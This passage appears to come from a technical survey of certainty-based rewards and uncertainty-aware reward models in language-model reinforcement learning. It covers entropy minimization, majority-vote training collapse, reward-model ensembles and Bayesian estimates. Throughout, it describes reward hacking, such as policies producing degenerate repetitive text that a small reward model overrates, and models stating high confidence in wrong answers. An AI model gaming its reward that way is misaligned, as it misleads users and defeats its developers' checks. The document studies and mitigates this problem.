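RLCR and similar methods reward a model for confidence that matches its accuracy, so they need a verifier to check its answers. Another family of methods uses no verifier and rewards the model for being certain, as measured by its own probabilities or by the agreement among its samples. These methods assume that the answers a model is most certain of are more often right.

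Rewarding a model's certainty works against calibration. Suppose a model has a favorite answer to each of 100 questions, gives it in half of its attempts, and is right about 50 of the favorites. If the model can't tell which 50, it maximizes a calibration reward by reporting 50% confidence in each favorite, but it maximizes a certainty reward by giving its favorite every time, including on the 50 questions where the favorite is wrong. Developers accept the risk of reinforcing wrong answers because answer keys are expensive and may not exist for problems at the edge of human expertise.

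### Five measures of certainty

*Token entropy* measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at one step of writing:

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

where v runs over every token the model could write next. With three candidates at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 (using natural logarithms). With candidates at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.11.

*Entropy over whole answers* applies the same formula to finished outputs. Semantic entropy, a common version, first groups outputs that mean the same thing. Entropy over answers can differ sharply from token entropy. Suppose a model chooses between two solution methods with equal probability at its first token, writes the next 99 tokens with complete certainty, and gets a different answer from each method. Its token entropy averages 0.007, but its entropy over answers is 0.69, the maximum for two options.

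*Sequence probability* is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. It leaves out the probabilities of the alternatives at each step and depends heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an output of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has 0.00003. Averaging the log probabilities of the tokens removes this effect.

*Self-certainty* measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

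KL(uniform ‖ π) = −log V − (1/V) Σ log π(v)

The sum gives every token equal weight, so self-certainty depends strongly on how close to zero the model sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of three tokens, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39 and a self-certainty of 0.93. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.199 and 0.001 have a higher entropy, 0.51, which indicates less certainty, but they also have a higher self-certainty, 1.82.

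*Majority agreement* doesn't use probabilities at all. The trainer samples several answers to a question and checks which ones match the most common answer.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that token entropy and sequence probability need calibration or an outside check before anyone can read them as the probability that an answer is right.

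### From certainty to a reward

Five methods show the range of designs:

| Method | Reward for one output |
|---|---|
| Intuitor | Self-certainty, averaged over the output's tokens |
| EM-RL (entropy minimization, by Agarwal and colleagues) | Log-probability of the output, or minus the sum of its token entropies |
| RLSF (reinforcement learning from self-feedback) | Gap in probability between the two likeliest tokens, averaged over the final answer |
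| EMPO | Share of the sampled outputs that have the same meaning |
| TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) | 1 if the answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0 |

This number then replaces the verifier's mark in an algorithm such as GRPO. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 15. Five attempts end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. Under TTRL, the attempts that end in 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. After GRPO's normalization, the wrong answer 12 has an advantage of +0.77, while the right answer 15 has −1.29, the same as 9. EMPO's rewards for 12, 15 and 9 are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, which become advantages of +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. EMPO penalizes the right answer slightly less than TTRL does, but still makes that answer less likely. With a verifier, 15 would have had an advantage of +1.73 and the other two answers −0.58.

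TTRL is named for the unlabeled test problems it trains on. The name can be misleading, because the method does change the model's weights.

The papers that introduced these methods report gains in maths and, for entropy minimization, also in code. Yang and colleagues suggest that entropy minimization achieves its gains by drawing out abilities the model already had. Following Agarwal and colleagues, they say the method works only if the starting model already gives good solutions a useful share of its probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems in question.

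### Why a certainty reward sharpens what is already there

A small calculation shows where the gains come from. Take a model that gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Reward each answer with the logarithm of its starting probability, and subtract β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For any fixed reward r, the distribution with the highest total is

π*(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

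where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With r = log π_start and β = 1, the exponential is just π_start(y), so the optimum is proportional to the square of each starting probability. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Answer A gains whether or not it is right. If B is the right answer, the model's accuracy on this question falls from 30% to 24%.

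Training rarely stops there, because the trainer recomputes the reward from the updated model. If each round also measures the penalty from the latest model, a second round raises A to 0.87 and a third to 0.98. A fixed reference copy doesn't necessarily prevent this. When the reward is the current model's log-probability and β is 1, the total is

Σ π log π − Σ π log(π/π_start) = Σ π log π_start

The spread of π has dropped out, and the expression is largest when A has all the probability.

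In He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a theorem covers majority voting. If an answer holds a share p of the model's probability and wins the vote, the optimum for that round is

p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which turns 0.5 into 0.73 at β = 1. Repeated updates drive the share to 1 as long as the same answer keeps winning. He and colleagues checked this on four maths problems with 1,024 samples each. The leading answers started with between 7% and 15% of the samples and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. The team extends the argument to entropy and sequence probability with a proof sketch. Self-certainty fits less neatly, because a likelier output doesn't always have a higher self-certainty, but it also favors concentrated distributions.

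For a single problem, sharpening can at best make one attempt as accurate as a majority vote over many attempts by the original model, and the vote requires no extra training. Sharpening also makes mistakes harder to detect. Kalai and colleagues reduced errors by having models abstain when two of their answers disagreed, but a fully sharpened model gives the same answer both times, even when it is wrong.

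### Five rewards on one model

He et al. compared five certainty rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. They trained it with GRPO on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, with eight samples per problem. They tested it on two years of the AIME contest and one year of the AMC, and averaged accuracy over 32 solutions to each problem.

Early in training, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as or better than rewarding the true answer. Later, accuracy fell while agreement among the samples kept rising, so the reward alone would not have shown the decline.

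The five rewards failed in three ways:

- *Slow decline.* Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest and did not collapse within one pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that majority voting avoids some tricks because it compares only final answers, and that self-certainty pushes less aggressively than a reward for probability itself.
- *Shrinking answers.* With sequence probability as the reward, the model wrote ever shorter outputs, since each additional token lowers the product.
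- *Repetition.* With either token entropy or the average log-probability as the reward, the model padded its outputs with repeated text. Repeated tokens are easy to predict, so they improve the average.

The last failure depends on how the reward treats output length. He and colleagues averaged the entropy rewards over length, while Agarwal and colleagues used plain sums, according to Yang and colleagues. A sum of log-probabilities ranks outputs exactly as sequence probability does, so it would favor short answers instead of repetition. Comparing reports of entropy minimization therefore requires checking how each team handled length.

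To see what happens to individual problems, the team also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with the average log-probability as the reward. After 100 passes, the model's most likely answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with.

### When collapse comes

The timing of collapse depended heavily on the training settings. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, but it stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. More samples make the vote more reliable, but they also strengthen the push toward the winning answer. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into single-problem updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates used votes from an outdated version of the model. A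 KL penalty with weight 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, which is unsurprising because the formula for p* multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^200 at that weight. With the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The starting model also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of Qwen fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 did not collapse during the run. Within a family, larger models collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter version.

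In experiments by He and colleagues, nearly every setting that produced a clear gain eventually lost it, and they found no lasting remedy through tuning. They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the starting model determines its timing "rather than engineering choices", which is a stronger claim than their results support. Engineering choices moved the collapse from 20 steps to 1,000. Self-certainty stayed stable at every number of samples they tried, although it brought little improvement, and the fine-tuned Qwen model might have collapsed later or not at all.

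He and colleagues trained on subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while the answers got worse. Across three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did. The team attributes the stability to the model memorizing answers to particular problems in a small set without changing its general behavior. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved only half as far from its starting point, in KL divergence, as the one trained on 512.

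### What predicts success

Sharpening helps when a model's most confident answers tend to be right. To check this in advance, He and colleagues propose letting the model collapse. They train it with majority voting and record the step at which *reward accuracy* falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of samples that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the true answer. In the example with eight attempts, it is one in eight. The attempt ending in 9 correctly gets no reward, but the five ending in 12 wrongly get one and the two ending in 15 wrongly get none.

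Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary RLVR with true answers. The timing of collapse predicted these gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts and its chance in one attempt. With settings that speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Testing them all took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training each one with RLVR.

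The team defines reward accuracy by comparing the vote with the true answer, so the test needs true answers, although they say it doesn't. A developer without labels would have to detect collapse in another way, for instance by checking whether the model gives the same answer to unrelated problems. Seven models is also a small sample for judging a predictor. The test predicts improvement rather than final accuracy, so a model that ranks low could still end up more accurate than one that ranks high.

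Low starting entropy can't replace this test, since a model can also have low entropy because it is confidently wrong. Base models, which started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions, did collapse sooner.

### Collapse through coupling between problems

The sharpening argument treats each problem separately. It explains why a model settles on wrong answers, but not why adding problems makes training fail, or why a collapsed model may give the same answer to everything. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes both effects to the model parameters that problems share.

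In a simple example, each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The model leans toward plus on half of the problems and toward minus on the other half. It also has a general preference for one sign, which affects its answers to every problem. At first, training on the two halves pushes this preference in opposite directions, and the effects cancel. Then a few chance samples tip it slightly toward plus. The model becomes more certain on the plus problems, which strengthens their effect on the preference, and less certain on the minus problems, which weakens theirs. The preference grows until it can switch the model's minus answers to plus. In a language model, a bias toward short answers or a particular number could grow in the same way.

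Ding turns this into equations. Let p_i be the probability that the model answers plus on problem i, and let z_i be its log-odds, log[p_i/(1 − p_i)]. With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem trained alone is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is positive when the model leans toward plus and negative when it leans toward minus. With N problems, each z_i changes at the rate

(η/N) F(z_i) + η λ² × (average of F over all problems)

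where η is the step size and λ measures how strongly the shared preference affects each problem. The first term sharpens the problem's own answer. It shrinks as N grows, because training visits each problem less often. The shared term doesn't shrink.

The outcome depends on whether each problem sharpens before the shared bias becomes large. The bias grows only while problems are undecided, which for three samples means that the favored answer has a probability below 0.79. Problems in a small set pass this point early, while those in a large set stay undecided for longer, which gives the bias time to take over. The experiment by He and colleagues is consistent with this, since 600 steps with batches of 32 visit each problem 600 times in a set of 32 but only about 38 times in a set of 512.

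The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² log[F_max/F_start])

where F_max is 0.096, the highest value F can take, F_start is its value at the starting confidence, and 2.6 is a constant that Ding fitted to simulations. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model starts with a probability of 0.62 for each favored answer. F_start is then 0.058 and the formula gives about 510 problems. In the simulations, the critical number was 536. It ranged from 189 for models that started at 0.54 to 8,740 for models that started at 0.75. In collapsing runs, agreement rose to 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of chance.

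Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to pick which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. One version computed its answer in a way that cancelled any preference for one answer that was shared across all inputs, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared preference back, collapse returned, and nearly every run failed when the preference was strong enough. This is good evidence that a shared preference can cause collapse, at least in this kind of network.

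The theory's quantitative predictions were less accurate there. Computed from the untrained network, they separated risky runs from safe ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but underestimated how often collapse would occur. One network was so confident at the start that its predicted risk was zero, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A proposed remedy adds a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across problems. It prevented collapse in the simulations without hurting accuracy. In the Transformer, the answers stayed balanced but followed an arbitrary rule unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance.

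Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so the explanation for He and colleagues' threshold between 128 and 512 problems is still a hypothesis. The two papers' results on group size also seem to conflict. In Ding's simulations, larger groups of samples raised the number of problems needed for collapse, whereas He and colleagues found that larger groups led to collapse in fewer steps. Both results could hold, since the first is about the size of the training set and the second is about training time, but nobody has shown that they do in a language model.

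### Where certainty rewards help

These rewards are most useful for a small set of problems from one field with no answer key. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC. Accuracy rose and then held steady, and it also improved on the 2024 AIME, which was not part of the training. When they used the same method on DAPO-17k, accuracy rose and then fell, as it usually does. A developer can therefore adapt a model to a particular batch of questions without labels and still get some of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

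Accuracy can improve even when the votes are wrong. In another experiment, the team trained the model on 32 problems on which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, yet accuracy on the AIME and AMC had improved. In a related test, the team trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where its most confident sample was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Those two were a favorable choice because they were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so its confident samples on them were already mostly right.

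When training on wrong labels improves a model's results, the improvement can't come from learning the labels. He and colleagues think that sharpening carries over to other problems, where the model's confidence is more justified. They also cite an earlier study that attributes early gains to learning the expected output format, and later losses to suppressing the transitional words that help a model reason. Under both explanations, such training can add only a limited amount, since a model has to learn the format only once.

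On large datasets, a developer could stop training before the decline begins, but would need at least a small set of labeled problems to know when to stop, because the reward doesn't show it. Several teams have instead tried to make the votes more reliable. Co-Rewarding compares answers across related versions of a question, SCRL discards uncertain majorities, and TTRL-Guard intervenes when answers that may be right start to disappear from the votes. Yang and colleagues judge that these safeguards reduce the reinforcement of errors, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

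### Entropy as an aid to a correctness reward

Many methods with "entropy" in their name still use a verifier and don't reward certainty. The verifier determines whether an output becomes more or less likely, and entropy determines where or how strongly the update applies. Yang and colleagues call this entropy-assisted RLVR. Some of these methods concentrate the update on high-entropy tokens, where the model had several plausible options. Others weight questions by how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. CURE guides exploration by starting new attempts from high-entropy tokens. Exploration is a concern because training with true answers also lowers entropy, though He and colleagues found that majority voting lowers it faster.

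A trainer can use entropy to select which tokens to train on. Suppose a model solving an equation chooses between factoring, with probability 0.6, and substitution, with probability 0.4. The entropy at this token is 0.67. Later, the model copies a number with probability 0.99, where the entropy is 0.06. A trainer that uses only tokens with entropy above 0.5 includes the token where the model chooses a method and skips the copied number.

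Suppose two of eight attempts use substitution and get the right answer, while the other six use factoring and get a wrong one. With a verifier, the two right attempts each get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The update at the selected token therefore makes substitution more likely, although the model used factoring more often. If the six wrong attempts agreed on an answer, a majority vote would instead make factoring more likely, with an advantage of +0.58 for each factoring attempt and −1.73 for each substitution attempt. Entropy selects the same token in both cases, but only the verifier's reward favors the method the model used less often.

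ETTRL uses entropy to decide where to branch, but its labels come from a majority vote, as He and colleagues' classification shows. No answer key corrects those labels, so ETTRL can reinforce a wrong majority answer just as TTRL can. Yang and colleagues nevertheless include ETTRL among the methods that retain a separate correctness signal.

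## Uncertainty in the reward model

Several methods estimate how wrong a reward model's score might be and make RLHF more cautious where the estimate is high. The score can be very uncertain even when the policy is confident in its answer.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that shows the difference between a policy's uncertainty and a reward model's. A policy that had trained too long against a small reward model was asked for a company that gives back to the community, and its answer degenerated into strings such as "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance". The policy was probably near certain of each repeated token, as in the repetitive outputs that some certainty rewards produced. The small reward model gave the answer 7.1 points, while a much larger one gave it −0.9. The small model's training data contained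 ordinary answers and probably nothing like this one, so a good estimate of its uncertainty would have been high.

Conversely, a policy may give equal probability to two openings for a letter of condolence, while the reward model scores both reliably because it was trained on many such letters.

### Why optimization finds the errors

Suppose a reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If an answer scores s points above average, its expected true quality is only

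s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

points above average. When the variances are equal, half of the apparent advantage is error. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, therefore selects for error as well as quality. Reinforcement learning does the same by making high-scoring answers more likely.

In this simple model, true quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. True quality can fall when errors are larger on unfamiliar answers, because the highest scores then come increasingly from poor answers that the reward model overrates. Training also moves the policy toward such answers, while the reward model's training data stay fixed. A KL penalty slows this movement but also holds back good changes.

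### Disagreement among several reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. When the models disagree about an answer, the disagreement mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, since models trained on the same comparisons can still differ where those comparisons provide little information.

Scores from different reward models need a common zero point before they can be compared. Preference training fixes only the difference between two answers' scores. If one model scores a pair of answers 5 and 4 and another scores them 1 and 0, both predict the same preference, even though their scores for each answer differ by 4 points. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore add a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

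Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the main early experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and used its preferences to train five 44-million-parameter reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the small models and measured the result with the gold model.

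With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of five reward models improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average prevented it. With PPO, these last two methods needed a KL penalty of weight 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

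Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models in each set had similar accuracy on data like their training data. But two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies. Ensembles from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from one run, and both beat single models.

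Some errors remained because every reward model in the ensemble made them. Policies tuned for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies tuned for summary quality became too wordy, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Coste and colleagues' set-up was less likely to reveal such errors because it used another reward model to evaluate the policies, so a habit that both the ensemble and the evaluator overrated would look like an improvement.

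Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving one pretrained network several linear scoring heads and taking the lowest score. However, the heads then lack the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

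### A predicted distribution of scores

A single reward model can also predict a range of scores. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, built URM, which predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. Its training data contain a rating R for each quality. One version of URM learns by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimizing

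log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

The best s² for a set of similar answers is the average squared distance between their ratings and μ. If raters disagree about these answers, s stays large no matter how many ratings the developer collects. URM's spread therefore mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty.

Another version draws a random score from the predicted distribution and minimizes its squared distance from R. The expected loss is (μ − R)² + s², which is lowest at s = 0, so training pushes the predicted uncertainty toward zero. This version produced URM's best result, 92.9 on RewardBench, compared with 92.5 for the reward model it started from. Lou and colleagues ran their uncertainty experiments on the maximum-likelihood version instead, which scored 91.7.

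Lou and colleagues trained an ensemble of three URMs, called URME, and measured epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between their scores. The gap was much larger for numerical calculations, which stood in for unfamiliar data, than for ordinary prompts. URM's own predicted spread was also larger on the calculations. This is useful, but training on ratings of familiar answers can't guarantee it, because those ratings don't show what spread to predict for unfamiliar ones.

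Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can differ in practice. *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which describes a different method also called URM, reports a correlation of only 0.29 between them on a set of assistant replies. For one comparison, its model gave a preference probability of 0.52, with epistemic uncertainty of 0.01 and aleatoric uncertainty of 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options. The model thus rated the two options as almost equally likely to be preferred, with very little epistemic uncertainty about that estimate.

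*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. It creates aleatoric uncertainty by reversing some of the preferences in the training data, and epistemic uncertainty by using samples from outside the training distribution. A developer can use the same test to find out which kinds of uncertainty a reward model's spread changes with.

### A posterior over the weights

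Bayesian reward models account for other weights that would have fitted the training data nearly as well. They represent the plausible weights with a probability distribution, called the posterior, and measure uncertainty by how much an answer's score varies across it.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, includes a version simple enough to calculate by hand. A pretrained network turns each answer into a list of features z, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty is

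u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),  H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers in each training comparison, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how much is known before training. Suppose there are two features, politeness and legal citations, and λ is 1. In 99 comparisons, the answers differ by one unit of politeness and never in their citations. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One unit of politeness has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one unit of legal citations has an uncertainty of 1.

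The formula depends on the features but not on which answer won, so u would still be 0.1 if people had split evenly over politeness. The value of u therefore reflects epistemic uncertainty but not disagreement among people.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues apply the same idea to LoRA weights, a small set of trainable weights added to a pretrained network. They approximate the posterior over these weights with a normal distribution centered on their trained values. The distribution is narrow in directions that the training data constrain. An answer's score is highly uncertain if it depends strongly on weights that the data constrain only weakly.

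They tested this in a set-up like Coste and colleagues', using a 70-million-parameter reward model and best-of-n sampling. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score began to fall at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward improved gold scores considerably. Ensembles also helped, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

The combination leaves out how much the members disagree, which is useful information. It averages their scores and treats their posterior uncertainties as independent, so the combined uncertainty shrinks as members are added, however much their scores differ. If two members score an answer 3 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, although the scores are 4 points apart.

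*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) extends the Bayesian approach to preferences that change. Its reward model infers a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations in the prompt.

### Turning uncertainty into a lower reward

Suppose five reward models score two answers. Four give answer A 2.75 and one gives it −1.0, so its mean is 2.0 and its spread, the standard deviation, is 1.5. Four give answer B 1.7 and one gives it 1.2, so its mean is 1.6 and its spread is 0.2. The rule for combining the scores decides which answer the training favors:

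| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Median | 2.75 | 1.7 |
| Mean minus one spread | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| Lowest score | −1.0 | 1.2 |

The mean and median favor A, and the three cautious rules favor B. If the developer subtracts k times the spread, B scores higher when k is above 0.31.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty from one formula:

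r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the possible scores r, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The adjusted score r̃ approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest possible score as β approaches zero. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Less caution about the reward is therefore needed when the KL penalty is strong, which makes sense because the penalty already keeps the policy near familiar answers. In the example, β = 1 gives 0.52 for A and 1.58 for B, while β = 5 gives 1.74 and 1.60, so A ranks higher again. The variance rule in the table corresponds to β = 1 but gives A 0.88 rather than 0.52, because it doesn't account for how far the one low score lies from the rest.

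GRPO compares each answer's score with the mean score of the group of answers to the same question, so a penalty has an effect only if it differs between those answers. A developer who distrusts all the scores for a question has to discard the question or reduce the weight of its whole update.

Lou and colleagues tried discarding comparisons with high uncertainty. In each round, a policy wrote several answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and URM ranked them to form pairs of better and worse answers. The policy then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. URM did so badly with all the pairs that the policy sometimes degenerated. When the policy trained on only the 50% of pairs with the lowest uncertainty, URM outperformed the reward model normally recommended for that policy.

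Lou and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO and penalized answers whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the policy's answers beat the starting model's in 60.2% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all gave better results, and 50 gave the best. They explain that the stricter thresholds left too few usable answers.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead reduces a reward's weight according to both epistemic uncertainty and uncertainty about people's preferences. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in GridWorld, a simple environment of squares on a board. This is weak evidence about language models, whose possible answers are far more varied.

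### Which estimate to trust

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of small scoring heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, the Bayesian linear head described above, and dropout, which rescores an answer several times with random parts of the network switched off. It trains them on three preference datasets with starting models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and tests them on RewardBench.

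Each method gives a score and an interval around it. A preference counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. In the example above, if each interval extends one spread on either side of the mean score, A's runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and B's from 1.4 to 1.8. These overlap, so the preference for A is not confident. The probability that people prefer A is 0.60 based on the mean scores, but it ranges from 0.21 to 0.89 across the intervals.

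The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small heads on one dataset. The choice and size of the starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that leave the pretrained network fixed did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models.

In the two models that *RewardUQ* examined in detail, the predicted preference probabilities had an expected calibration error below 0.1, and the error of their bounds was below 0.01. The bound error is a lenient test, since an interval from 0 to 1 would always pass it. The ranking score is more demanding because it rewards correct confident preferences and penalizes wrong ones. *RewardUQ* didn't train any policy with these reward models, so it doesn't show which uncertainty estimate best prevents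 reward hacking.

Some reward models write out a verdict instead of producing a score directly. Lou and colleagues included two of them in their RewardBench comparison, where GPT-4o scored 86.7 and a 70-billion-parameter judge from Salesforce scored 92.7. These figures measure how often the verdict was right, not whether the judge was less confident when it was wrong.

### When the reward model scores single steps

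A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. The score can be a probability that the step is correct given that the earlier steps were. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that every step is correct, so small calibration errors compound. If each of ten steps has a 0.9 probability of being correct, all ten will be correct 35% of the time, but a model that scores each step 0.95 would put that figure at 60%.

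A developer can recalibrate a reward model that scores individual steps by replacing each score with the fraction of steps with that score that were correct. An incorrect step that scored above a correct one will usually still score higher after this change. The correction may also become inaccurate once training changes the kinds of steps the policy writes.

A recalibrated score doesn't show how uncertain the reward model is about that score. A score of 0.6 may be based on thousands of similar steps, 60% of which were right, or on very little evidence. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe EDU-PRM, which splits a solution into steps at tokens where the model that wrote it had high entropy. This makes training data easier to produce, but the entropy doesn't show how reliable the resulting step scores are.

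### Where caution fails

Methods that measure uncertainty by the spread of reward scores can miss errors that the reward models share. If all five models overrate long answers, their scores agree and the penalty is small. The same happens if they all share the preference for high stated confidence that Leng and colleagues found in reward models. Using models from different pretraining runs helps, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles still rewarded bad habits. A posterior around one trained model can have the same problem, because the plausible weights all lie close to a single solution.

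Penalizing uncertainty can also suppress good answers. Answer A might be an original solution that four reward models score highly and one scores too low. Subtracting the spread then trains the policy to prefer the safer answer B. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the lowest score can reduce performance for this reason, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that it performed worse than their other rules. One remedy is to have people judge the answers with the highest epistemic uncertainty and train the reward model on their judgments. If A is good, its score then becomes more certain and the penalty shrinks. This takes human time, and it works less well for aleatoric uncertainty.

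Even a perfect penalty on the reward model's uncertainty wouldn't teach the policy to report doubt. The policy learns to write answers that the reward model scores reliably, but the user never sees the uncertainty estimate. The policy may still state 99% confidence in a wrong answer if that answer resembles the reward model's training data.

### UALIGN

*UAlign* (Xue, Mi and colleagues, 2024) incorporates the policy's own uncertainty into the reward model. It samples ten answers to each factual question, then computes their semantic entropy and a "confidence", which is the share that are correct according to a reference answer. If none of the ten is correct, the target answer becomes "Sorry, I don't know."

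Two more models learn to predict these numbers from the question alone. The reward model receives the question, an answer and both numbers, and learns to predict whether the answer is correct. PPO then trains the policy, whose prompt also includes the two predicted numbers.

For Llama-3-8B, the reward model's accuracy changed as follows:

| Numbers given to the reward model | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ-Open | LSQA (not in training) |
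|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 79.0% | 67.5% | 70.1% |
| Semantic entropy | 82.1% | 77.9% | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| Confidence | 85.4% | 84.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Both | 86.7% | 86.4% | 72.0% | 74.6% |

Zhang and colleagues list semantic entropy as UALIGN's signal, but most of the gain came from confidence, probably because confidence predicts how often the policy answers a question correctly. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, any given answer is probably right, even before the reward model examines it. This information helps the reward model on average, but it could lead the model to accept a rare wrong answer to an easy question.

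The policy improved less than the reward model did. On the three training datasets, Llama-3-8B answered 70.7% of the questions it was known to be able to answer, up from 68.0% when PPO didn't use the uncertainty numbers. The share of all questions that it either answered correctly or rightly declined rose from 41.7% to 43.7%. This share was slightly higher, at 44.3%, without semantic entropy. On LSQA, UALIGN beat every other method with Llama, but a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning did better on known questions with Mistral-7B (79.2% against 76.3%).

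Unlike URM and the Bayesian models, UALIGN's reward model doesn't estimate its own error. It uses information about the policy's knowledge but still gives a single score, so it offers no direct protection when an answer is unlike the training data. Xue and colleagues tested it only on short factual questions. For a biography or a long argument, generating ten samples would take far more computation, and one confidence number couldn't show which claims were uncertain.

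## What the signal is checked against

When the model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA states 70% confidence, it is predicting that its answer will match a reference string. Matching the reference usually coincides with being correct, but a correct answer may be marked wrong if it says "NYC" where the reference has "New York City". Other methods check answers against a test suite, a later event or another model's judgment, so 70% confidence is a prediction about the result of that check instead.

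### What 70% means under each check

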